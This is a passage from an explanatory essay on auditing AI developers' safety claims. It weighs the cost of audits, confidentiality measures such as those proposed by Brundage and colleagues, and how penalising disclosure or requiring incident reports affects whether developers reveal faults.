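Refusing a safe system deprives people of its benefits. In the example, a customer using the better audit turns away 76 safe systems whose developers had truthfully vouched for them. Auditing also takes time, and if the delay used up more than about 30 percent of the benefit from every safe system that passed, the customer would gain nothing over refusing every system. This is a good reason to make audits fast and reserve slow ones for dangerous uses, but a weaker reason to skip them. HAWK's reviewers missed its flaw, but the wait still protected users, because nobody had deployed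 the scheme when Claude found the attack.

An audit may also leak the kind of information Anthropic declines to publish. Companies already manage a similar problem when they show their accounts to financial auditors and possible buyers. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The full findings could go to the board and in some cases to regulators, and a shorter version to the public.

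These measures protect secrets from the auditor's carelessness. They do less for the public, who must trust the auditor about whatever the short version omits, as readers of METR's November assessment had to. A trusted verdict may be enough for a customer deciding on a contract, but a government will find it harder to use one to justify a new law, because its opponents cannot examine the basis for it.

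The most troubling objection is that developers may respond to refusal by keeping quiet about problems. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its classifier and raised its own risk rating. If customers respond by leaving for a company that discloses nothing, other developers will learn that disclosure loses customers. In the example, suppose that harsh treatment of honest companies raises the share of unsafe developers who claim safety from 60 to 90 percent. The claim then raises the chance of safety only to 81 percent, and even the better audit brings it to 95.0 percent, just under the 95.2 that the customer needs. Punishing companies for disclosing bad news could therefore cancel out the benefit of a good audit.

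Compulsory reporting helps because a company that must report its incidents cannot gain a clean record by staying silent. California and the European Union both require reports of serious incidents, though both rely on the company to notice and admit them. Customers can help by checking whether a developer has fixed a fault it admitted before they decide whether to penalise it. The admission gives them evidence, whereas they have only the word of a developer that reports no faults and allows no outside inspection.
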